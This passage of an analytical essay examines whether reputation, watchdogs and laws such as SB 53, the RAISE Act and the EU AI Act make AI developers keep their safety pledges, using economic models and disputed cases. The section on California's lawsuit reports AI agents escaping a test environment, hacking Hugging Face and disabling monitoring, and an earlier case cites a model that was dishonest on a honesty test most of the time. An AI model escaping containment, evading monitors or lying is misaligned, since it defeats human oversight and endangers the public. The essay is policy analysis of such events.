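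The relationship partly survives once customers know the truth. They can still reward good signs and punish bad ones, as in the customer model, though less effectively than if they saw everything. If hard work produces a good sign 90 per cent of the time and slacking 30 per cent, the patient firm's average payoff is between 1 and 1.83 under Cripps and colleagues' formula.

A reputation does not wear away if customers see conduct directly, because one deviation is then enough to show that the developer does not reliably keep its pledge. A developer can therefore maintain a reputation for punctual reports indefinitely, but a reputation for "sufficient" safeguards wears away because outsiders have only scattered hints to judge it by.

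Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh doubt. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Reputation in Markets* (2024) describe another model by Mailath and Samuelson, which has one. In this model, a new firm, which may be competent or inept, occasionally replaces the old one at random, and customers don't see the change. If effort costs little enough, a competent firm can keep working hard forever, because customers never become sure of it and a bad result always damages its reputation. This equilibrium disappears if firms are never replaced. It also disappears if they are replaced every period, because yesterday's record then gives customers no information about today's firm. AI developers also change, as they get new executives, owners and sources of money. Customers who reassess a developer after such a change give it a reason to protect even a very long record.

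A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on what kind of news reaches customers. Wolitzky summarises work by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn on a firm whose quality depends on its past investment. If customers hear only of breakthroughs, a well-regarded firm stops investing until its reputation has faded. If they hear only of breakdowns, a well-regarded firm keeps investing to avoid one, but a firm that has suffered one may stop investing permanently. By analogy, a safety certificate might make a well-regarded developer complacent. Public incident reports would keep it careful, but would give a developer that had already lost its reputation little reason to improve unless customers could also hear good news about it.

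A record of past conduct is useful only if it survives. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a patient player who can easily erase his past actions, while an honest player never does. The opportunist sometimes behaves well until his good record is long enough to exploit. Yet if the game lasts long enough, he earns little more than the lowest payoff the other players could force on him. Being able to erase his actions helps him little, because a clean record is weak evidence when the bad parts could have been removed. A developer that can quietly edit the safety policy on its own website has the same problem, and it would gain from an outsider who keeps dated copies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to developers' policies on a public dashboard, according to Gallagher, who writes for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their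 own safety commitments*.

### When an honest report looks like guilt

Better detection can also backfire. In the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), a car mechanic's wish to look good destroys the whole value of the relationship with customers.

Motorists come to the mechanic one after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth -2. An honest mechanic gets the same payoff as she does. If she stays away, both get 0. Later motorists can see which repairs he made but not which the cars needed, and they think there is a small chance that he is a crook who replaces every engine.

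An honest mechanic will sometimes, by bad luck, see several cars in a row that need a new engine. At some point, one more replacement will convince motorists that he is a crook, and they will stay away for good. If the next car also needs an engine, he can replace it, gain 1 today and never work again. Or he can do a useless tune-up and lose 2, which proves that he isn't a crook and could earn him 1 in every later period. He prefers the tune-up if his discount factor δ exceeds 0.75.

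The motorist who arrives at that moment can foresee that she will get a tune-up whatever is wrong with her car. A tune-up is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she stays away. The mechanic therefore loses his business one replacement earlier, and he faces the same temptation at that point. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so nobody hires him even though he is almost certainly honest.

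This version assumes that motorists always return to a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Without that assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but Wolitzky's notes give the proof that an honest mechanic's average payoff still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient. Patience made larger promises credible in the election and customer models, but here it makes things worse, because a mechanic who cares about the future will act against today's customer's interests to protect his reputation.

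*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) finds that this result requires customers to be free to stay away, and to learn nothing more about the mechanic when they do. Any conduct good enough to attract them must also carry some risk of looking bad. Telling customers how earlier repairs turned out doesn't save the mechanic unless that information is perfect, but he is safe if they think a mechanic who always makes the right repair is much more likely than a crook. Ely and Välimäki add that the losses are avoidable when everyone takes a long view. A government agency that expects to deal with a developer for ten years can continue through a run of bad news and learn from it, which a passing customer has no reason to do.

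For an AI developer, the equivalent of replacing the engine is announcing that a model has reached a danger threshold. A developer that tests thoroughly will make such announcements more often than one that barely tests. If customers and regulators count each announcement against the developer, it will be tempted to run weaker tests or to read ambiguous results as reassuring.

Anthropic had this kind of problem under its old policy. A finding that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, and GovAI reports that the company itself argued this gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make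 unreasonable calls. Like the mechanic, Anthropic stood to lose more from a true report than from a false one, but the pressure on it came mainly from what the policy required after such a finding, whereas the mechanic fears what customers will think of him.

Anthropic responded by no longer tying itself to a pause, so an honest finding would have less serious consequences for the company. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, repeats another commentator's argument that a developer which cannot trust itself to measure what would trigger a pause has shown that self-governance failed. I think critics are right that somebody else should do the measuring, since that would remove the developer's temptation to shade the results while keeping its promise to pause. The audience can help by punishing developers for skipping tests or hiding findings, and by treating the findings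 themselves as ordinary information.

### Experiments with voters

All these models take for granted that people who notice a broken promise respond to it. Two experiments with voters bear on that.

In one experiment, by Born and colleagues in 2018, politicians made non-binding promises about how they would split money with their group. According to Kumar, promises had an inverted-U effect on voters' beliefs and votes. Larger promises helped up to a point, after which voters found them less credible. The election model has a similar limit, but belief there drops suddenly once a candidate promises too much, whereas an inverted U suggests a gradual decline. The experiment is better evidence of which promises people believe beforehand than of how they treat someone who breaks one.

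Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, in *Making Policies Matter*, studied that question more directly during two consecutive mayoral elections in the Philippines. They asked candidates for their promises on several policies, then shared the answers with randomly selected voters. Voters who heard only the current promises shifted towards candidates whose promises were close to their own preferences. Those who also heard the promises from the previous election rewarded incumbents who had kept theirs, and rated them as more honest and more competent. Because the voters were selected at random, the information must explain the difference.

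So people can value a kept promise even where many politicians buy votes, as long as someone reminds them what the promise was. But voters who depended on a candidate's personal favours responded only weakly. Cruz and colleagues also calculate that buying votes is still more effective for a candidate than informing voters, which explains why candidates don't inform them. A business customer with a large discount or early access to new models may be in much the same position as those voters. And if developers find it cheaper to cut prices than to publicise the pledges they kept, customers will need to hear about those pledges from somebody else.

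### What companies can show for the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments of 2023. It scored the 15 companies that signed that year, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required, so leaks and press reports did not count.

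The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, then Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

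| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing by attempted misuse | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates the companies' performance. Half of them make no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label and received full marks. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 per cent.

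The bottom figure, for weight security, is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The averages differ because they list Palantir among 11 companies with no points in the text but give it full marks in their table. Either way, most of the signatories had published nothing to show that they protect their weights as promised.

A low score means that outsiders could not have noticed a breach, not that the companies broke the promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail might help a thief. In the formula, q is low, and the companies may or may not be keeping the promise. An auditor who can inspect the defences and keep the details secret could tell whether they are.

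The scoring also shows how hard it is to agree on what these pledges require. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, using the same documents, and agreed on 76 per cent of them. Scattered customers are unlikely to agree more often. Some pledges, such as the commitment to protecting children, are too vague to settle what counts as keeping them. Meta earned the point for that commitment by working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

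Several companies had already said they were keeping their pledges, but Wang and colleagues reject some of these claims. Meta said it shared information about risks by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited the rewards it pays for reports of security flaws but did not say whether the scheme covers its AI systems. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier inquiry by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories about their progress. All but Inflection answered. The magazine found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information and public reporting.

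METR's index and the scoring of twelve frameworks cover what companies have published under the Seoul pledge, but not whether they follow it. The best evidence of how companies behave comes from disputes over particular models.

### Three disputed cases

Gallagher collects several such disputes. The Midas Project made the allegations itself, so her account is written from the accuser's side, but she includes the companies' replies.

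In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

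On 12 February, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises fresh risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, which would mean that the public used it for seven days before Google announced it.

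xAI, Elon Musk's company, published its first framework in February 2025, but it consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller one followed in August, six months after the deadline the company had accepted in Seoul. The new framework included a numerical limit, which is rare: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher answers that a model which carries out tasks on its own is, if anything, more dangerous when it is dishonest. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

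The xAI case is the easiest to judge. The company set a numerical limit, its model exceeded it, and, according to Gallagher, the exemption for coding appeared only when xAI needed it. Google's case depends on a fact that only Google knows, so an auditor with access could settle it quickly. OpenAI's case depends on how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and customers would have no particular reason to accept an auditor's reading over the company's.

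In all three cases outsiders noticed that something was wrong within weeks or months. But q, the chance that a developer loses its good name after a breach, can still be low. Somebody has to notice the breach, the audience has to agree that the developer broke its word, and enough of its members have to act. If the chance of the first step is 80 per cent, and each later step has a 50 per cent chance of following the one before it, q is only 0.2. With p = 10, δ = 0.8 and u = 0, the limit is then 4.4. More watchdogs could raise q to at most 0.25. A way of settling what a pledge means, if it made agreement certain, would raise q to 0.4 and the limit to 6.2.

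### What a breach costs

Gallagher describes the companies' explanations but names no customer, investor or regulator who punished any of the three. She writes in her subtitle that no one is making the companies follow their rules. A year earlier, Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that public pledges put a company's reputation at stake, but that a company that withdraws from one faces "minimal immediate repercussions", and perhaps none if nobody is watching.

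Wildeford's main example is Google. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project called Maven, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it dismissed employees who protested. In early 2025 it removed the promise, citing competition and the state of the world. Wildeford allows that the change may have been right. Still, the employees who had enough influence to win the promise in 2018 could not make the company keep it.

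These arguments are reasonable, but neither Gallagher nor Wildeford measured what a breach cost. That requires estimating how the developer would have fared if it had kept its word, which is difficult in a booming market. Suppose a developer's revenue would have grown from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year, but a breach drives away a tenth of its customers and revenue reaches only $27 billion. Newspapers will report that revenue nearly tripled, and hardly anyone will notice the $3 billion loss, which might be far more than the developer saved by breaking its pledge.

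The timing makes matters worse, because each disputed case above involved releasing a new or improved model. Any anger over the breach therefore coincided with enthusiasm for the product. This was true even in Google's case, where the evidence came a week after Deep Think, because that evidence was the launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another improvement that would have raised sales.

Researchers could get around this by comparing customers of the same developer. If the developer broke a pledge about tests that matter to hospitals, for example, renewals by hospitals should fall relative to renewals by advertising agencies, whatever the new model's effect on overall sales. Researchers could also compare resignations and rejected job offers in safety teams with those in the rest of the company. Developers hold most of these figures and have little reason to publish them. The effect on funding is even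 harder to study, because private companies raise money infrequently, and investors who expected the breach will have already allowed for it in the price.

Regulation is the slowest and least targeted penalty. If one developer's breach persuades lawmakers to impose a rule that costs six developers 3 units each, the industry pays 18, but the culprit pays only 3 and doesn't fall behind its rivals, since they pay the same. A fine for the individual breach avoids this problem, but requires a law that authorizes it.

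Even a good measurement of the penalties for broken promises would probably understate what reputation achieves. Developers choose which promises to break, and a sensible one breaks those for which it expects a small penalty. Breaches that would bring large penalties mostly do not happen, so nobody can observe those penalties. Small penalties for the breaches on record are therefore equally compatible with a reputation that prevents much worse breaches and one that prevents nothing.

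Developers have to make the same guess from the same poor evidence. If a breach costs a company $3 billion but the loss doesn't show up in its accounts, its rivals may conclude that breaking a pledge costs nothing, and the penalty would then not deter them.

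## What regulators can add, and when law weakens reputation

A government can fine a developer that breaks its word. The fine is published, so it stays visible even when the company is growing fast enough to hide lost sales. A government can also threaten a law that a promise would make unnecessary, or set conditions when a company needs its approval. Both can make developers promise more. But a law can also make a good reputation less valuable, and developers that relied on their reputation to back their promises then promise less.

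### A promise to head off a law

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety law that would cost a developer 10, and the developer gives the law a 40 per cent chance of passing. The government offers to drop the bill if the developer accepts a voluntary programme. Refusing leaves the developer with an expected cost of 4, so it will accept any programme that costs up to 4. If the chance of the law rises to 60 per cent, the limit rises to 6. A stricter law costing 15 would also raise the limit to 6, even with a 40 per cent chance of passing.

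Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed this kind of bargain over pollution. The regulator has a limit too, because it should refuse a programme that does less good than it could expect from the chance of a law. Bargaining power determines where the two sides settle between these limits, so a voluntary agreement may protect the environment better or worse than legislation would. It can do fairly well even under a modest threat, since a company that chooses its own methods may find cheaper ones. If its methods cost half as much as the law's, spending 4 achieves 80 per cent of what the law would have.

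Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, trace the threat of regulation to citizens who want a law but must organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Suppose the law would be worth 12 to them and the campaign would cost 5. If a company voluntarily gives them slightly more than 7, they have less than 5 left to gain and do not campaign. They end up about as well off as if they had campaigned and won. If the campaign would cost 9, the company need give them only slightly more than 3. Anything that makes campaigning cheaper therefore produces larger promises, even if no campaign happens. The researchers also found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups had grown. This fits the theory, though places where such groups grow may differ in other ways.

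A developer threatened with a law can also lobby to weaken it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 after further cuts. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that legislators made to answer opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. If lobbying can weaken a law this much, it also reduces what a company will promise to avoid that law.

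At the federal level, the threat was weaker still for much of this period. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes a strongly deregulatory policy that treated AI as a race with China, and an official plan from July 2025 that called for curbs on state regulation. The theory predicts small voluntary promises to Washington under those conditions. The loose wording of the September 2026 White House accord fits this prediction, although by then the government had more reason to worry about AI than a year earlier.

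Timing also weakens this route, because the developer has what it wanted once the legislature drops the bill. After that, the developer will keep its promise only if breaking it would revive the bill or damage its reputation, and a legislature that has moved on to other business may not take up the bill again.

The threat of a law also falls on the whole industry, so a developer can benefit from other developers' efforts to prevent it without contributing. Suppose a law would cost each of six developers 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so each expects to lose 4. A joint programme to prevent it would cost each member 2. If five join, legislators may see so little need to act that the chance of a law falls to 5 per cent. The sixth then expects to lose only 0.5 by staying out, compared with at least 2 by joining. If all six reason this way, nobody joins. A government can avoid this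 by offering to hold off on legislation only if every important developer signs.

### Conditions in exchange for consent

Sometimes a company needs a government's agreement before it can do something valuable. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its commercial arm, which a charity controlled, so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charitable assets and could have sued to stop the plan. OpenAI was also short of time, because SoftBank, an investor, could have cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not finished by the end of the year.

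In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let the plan go ahead, on terms recorded in a statement of no objection from Delaware and a memorandum of understanding with California. On safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, can order the company to reduce risks and can stop the release of a model, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of major changes to these arrangements.

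Most of these terms settle who makes a decision and leave the decision itself open. That suits such a bargain, because the attorneys general gave up much of their leverage when they consented. If OpenAI had instead promised to test each model for four more weeks, it would have received the benefit before having to keep the promise, like the developer that collects $10 million in January. A committee that can stop a release on its own authority can still do so years later.

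It is less certain that the committee will refuse a launch. The foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Committee members may find it hard to refuse colleagues who want to launch a model.

Regulators also have to wait for such an occasion. Other developers are not controlled by charities, so the same officials could not demand the same terms from them. A merger or a data centre permit might give another authority some leverage, but usually only over matters within its legal powers.

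### When a published promise becomes a legal duty

A legislature can avoid waiting by legally holding developers to promises they have already made. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does this for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

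The law lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside testers. But it lets the company choose the thresholds and the amount of testing. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risks and compliance, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

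New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, so New York's fell tenfold, as California's did.

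The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect those models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and report on each model's risks. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

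American law against deception is older and covers almost any business. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and it has long used this power to enforce privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy, and Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading them. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty came only after the second offence, but it shows that breaking a voluntary promise can become very expensive.

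| Law | Source of the safety standard | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mostly the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mostly the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The Act, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal deception law | Whatever the company has told the public | Often only an order at first, with large penalties for violating it |

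The White House accord has no penalty, so no official can fine a signatory for going without the outside auditor. A signatory would, however, have to carry out the audit if it wrote it into its California framework. It could also face a deception claim if it told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had. Signing the accord, which says what companies "should" do, creates neither liability by itself.

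### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had agreed to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

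According to press accounts, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. He contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict controls and constant oversight with signs that its agents had already been escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those assurances described what the company was doing at the time, so a court can compare them with the facts. A promise about future conduct is harder to call a lie, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind.

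OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the allegations.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. It would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The total will be trivial for OpenAI if the court counts each misleading statement as one violation, but it could be enormous if the court counts every user who relied on the statements. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains that Bonta also wants the court to order safer testing and make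 the company give up profits from the risky practices. Losing those profits would hurt more than a small fixed fine, because it would take away at least part of what OpenAI gained by being careless.

The case also shows how a company's honest reporting can be used against it. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that some agents had managed to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also counts at least 80 occasions on which, according to the attorney general's office, the company has admitted losing control of agents during testing. Other developers may decide to write less down, much as the mechanic in the earlier model avoids replacing an engine. But OpenAI's silence has also counted against it. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint claims that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.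 A court could protect honest reporting by lowering penalties for voluntary disclosure and raising them for obstruction.

Enforcement takes expertise and political will. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators. California also depends on the companies it regulates. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California is in a similar position to the hospital that has built its work around one model. Bonta sued anyway, which should make other developers take the state's threats more seriously.

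### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework but lets it choose what the framework contains, the company has an incentive to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise at least four weeks of outside testing for every model, or only "appropriate" testing. The precise promise would bring in $2 million a year from cautious customers, but each year the developer has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it by accident. A fine of $1 million makes the expected penalty $50,000 a year, so the precise promise is still worthwhile. But if the fine is $100 million, the expected penalty is $5 million a year, which is more than the promise brings in, so the developer will promise only "appropriate" testing.

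California's fines are thus probably too small to discourage many precise promises, but they are also too small to prevent many deliberate breaches. The developer in the earlier example would save $15 million by skipping a repair, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. A larger fine would deter more breaches but also give developers more reason to word their promises vaguely.

SB 53 gives companies some reason to keep their commitments vague. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a company that misses its own deadline through an honest mistake is still liable. A company that promised only "appropriate" testing would have a much better defence. The court can consider the severity of the violation, which should help companies whose violations are minor and accidental.

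Anthropic and OpenAI keep voluntary policies alongside their compliance frameworks, so they can also put their most demanding promises in the voluntary policies, which the state does not enforce. The ban on misleading statements still limits them, because it also covers what a developer says outside its framework about how it manages catastrophic risks. But showing that a statement misled people is harder than showing that a company missed a requirement in its own framework.

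A developer can also withdraw a promise that has become too expensive. SB 53 lets it change its framework as long as it explains the change within 30 days of making it, so the law mainly prevents it from abandoning a promise while pretending to keep it. This is still useful, because customers have to know about a change before they can punish the developer for it.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect in January. That fits the prediction that companies will promise less, but the company gave other reasons, including the pressure the old commitment put on its testing. Better evidence would come from counting the checkable promises in every large developer's documents before and after the law took effect, and comparing developers it covers with those it doesn't. If checkable promises fell only among companies the law covers, enforcement would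 be the more likely cause.

Legislators can prevent much of this retreat by setting minimum content for companies' rules, as European law partly does. A company may add as little as it likes to the minimum but cannot go below it. It is hard to know what the minimum should be while the technology changes every few months, which is one reason for letting companies write their own rules.

### Sanctions only for those who commit

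One way to avoid that difficulty is to let developers decide whether to commit, and to punish only those who commit and then cut corners. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea in a mathematical model of an AI race.

Two developers at a time compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs extra, while unsafe work is faster but may end in a disaster in which the unsafe developer loses everything. In the researchers' main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is 10,000 and takes 100 rounds of safe work to reach. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round at three levels of risk, calculated with the researchers' formulas.

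| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Both work safely | Both work unsafely | Unsafe developer against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 |

When the risk is 60 per cent, both developers would do better if both were safe, but each can gain by cutting corners while the other is careful. With this speed advantage, this conflict arises when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the developers are better off taking the risk. Above 78 per cent, safe work tends to spread without intervention.

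Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that copy whichever strategies earn most, and occasionally experiment, rather than calculating the best one. Before each race, the two developers can agree to work safely. A developer may decline, or agree and cheat. In one version, an honest partner can punish a cheat by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the partner. In another, an outside institution punishes cheats. Developers that never agreed are not punished.

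Without the option to commit, sanctions fall on all unsafe work. At low risk, sanctions that are powerful and easy to impose then suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. In the middle range of risk, much of the unsafe work continues if sanctions burden the punisher heavily. The option to commit improves both outcomes. At low risk, developers openly decline to commit and go ahead with risky work. In the middle range, most of them commit and keep their word. Safe strategies still dominate at high risk.

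In this model, developers have a reason to commit even when declining carries no penalty, because committed developers work safely only with partners who have also committed. At a risk of 60 per cent, a developer that declines meets unsafe rivals and earns 31, whereas two that commit earn 51 each. A developer that made a false commitment would earn 61 if it went unpunished, so sanctions are needed only to stop cheating.

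When Han and colleagues call unsafe work beneficial at low risk, they count only the developers' payoffs. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two unsafe developers together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. If each disaster also did the public more than about 106 per round in harm, slightly more than the two safe developers earn together, the public's expected loss would exceed that gain. A serious biological or cyber disaster could easily be worse than that, and a regulator would then be wrong to let developers decline.

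The model also assumes that partners and institutions always see who cheated, and that punishment slows the cheat's research. In practice, cheating may go undetected, and a fine may not slow research. Developers in the model can refuse to commit but cannot weaken the commitment. SB 53 roughly reverses this, because a large developer must have a framework but can commit to little in it. A developer that does this is much like one that refused to commit, except that customers may mistake its framework for a real commitment. A regulator could reduce that confusion by publishing a short list of standard commitments and requiring each developer to state which it accepts.

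### How a law can weaken a good name

Even a well-enforced law can reduce what reputation achieves. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) explain why in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, a study of bonuses inside companies. A court can enforce a bonus that depends on measured output, but one that depends on a manager's judgement rests on the company's reputation for fairness. If the company cheats, its workers stop believing in discretionary bonuses and it has to rely on enforceable ones. The better the enforceable bonuses work, the less the company loses by cheating. Good enough formal contracts can therefore make informal promises impossible to sustain, even promises that would have worked better. In other cases the two kinds of bonus support each other, and neither would be worthwhile alone.

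In the customer model, a law has a similar effect if it reassures customers about developers that have lost their good name. Let F be the fine for a breach that comes to light. The most costly safety promise a developer will keep is then

s ≤ [qδ(p − u) + q(1 − δ)F]/(1 − δ + qδ),

where q is the chance of detection, p the price and u what a developer earns after losing its reputation. The table keeps p at 10 and δ at 0.8.

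| Effect of the law | Chance of detection, q | Fallback, u | Fine, F | Most costly promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fine only | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Fine, and customers are reassured | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Larger fine, and customers are reassured | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Fine, reassurance and better detection | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A fine of 4 by itself raises the limit from 5 to 5.5. But suppose customers now think even a disgraced developer must meet some legal minimum, and pay it enough to leave a profit of 2 per period. Losing its reputation then hurts the developer less, and the limit drops to 4.5. Restoring the original limit of 5 takes a fine of 8. The fine must be this large because the developer pays it once but benefits from the better fallback in every later period. At this level of patience, each extra unit of fallback profit cancels 4 units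 of fine, whatever the chance of detection.

The public may still be safer. Suppose the legal minimum is 1 unit of safety, and customers pay for it through higher prices. If the promise of 4.5 units comes on top of that minimum, a trusted developer provides 5.5 units, compared with 5 before. A developer that nobody trusts provides 1 unit instead of none. This second increase may matter more if the main danger comes from the least careful developer.

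The more a law reassures customers, the more it crowds out reputation, and SB 53 should reassure them very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that the law does not prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose. A hospital therefore cannot infer from compliance that a model is safe, so it has little reason to go back to a developer that broke its word. An official safety certificate would give it more reason, and would need larger penalties behind it. The crowding out disappears if customers will also pay a trusted developer 2 more, since the gap between p and u is then unchanged.

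### Better detection and better rewards

The last row of the table suggests that a law does more good by raising the chance of detection than by imposing fines alone. Doubling that chance raises the limit to 6, despite the better fallback. Even without any fine, the limit would be 5.3.

Several provisions of SB 53 could help detection. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Employees who manage these risks can report violations, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to it, the developer must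 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

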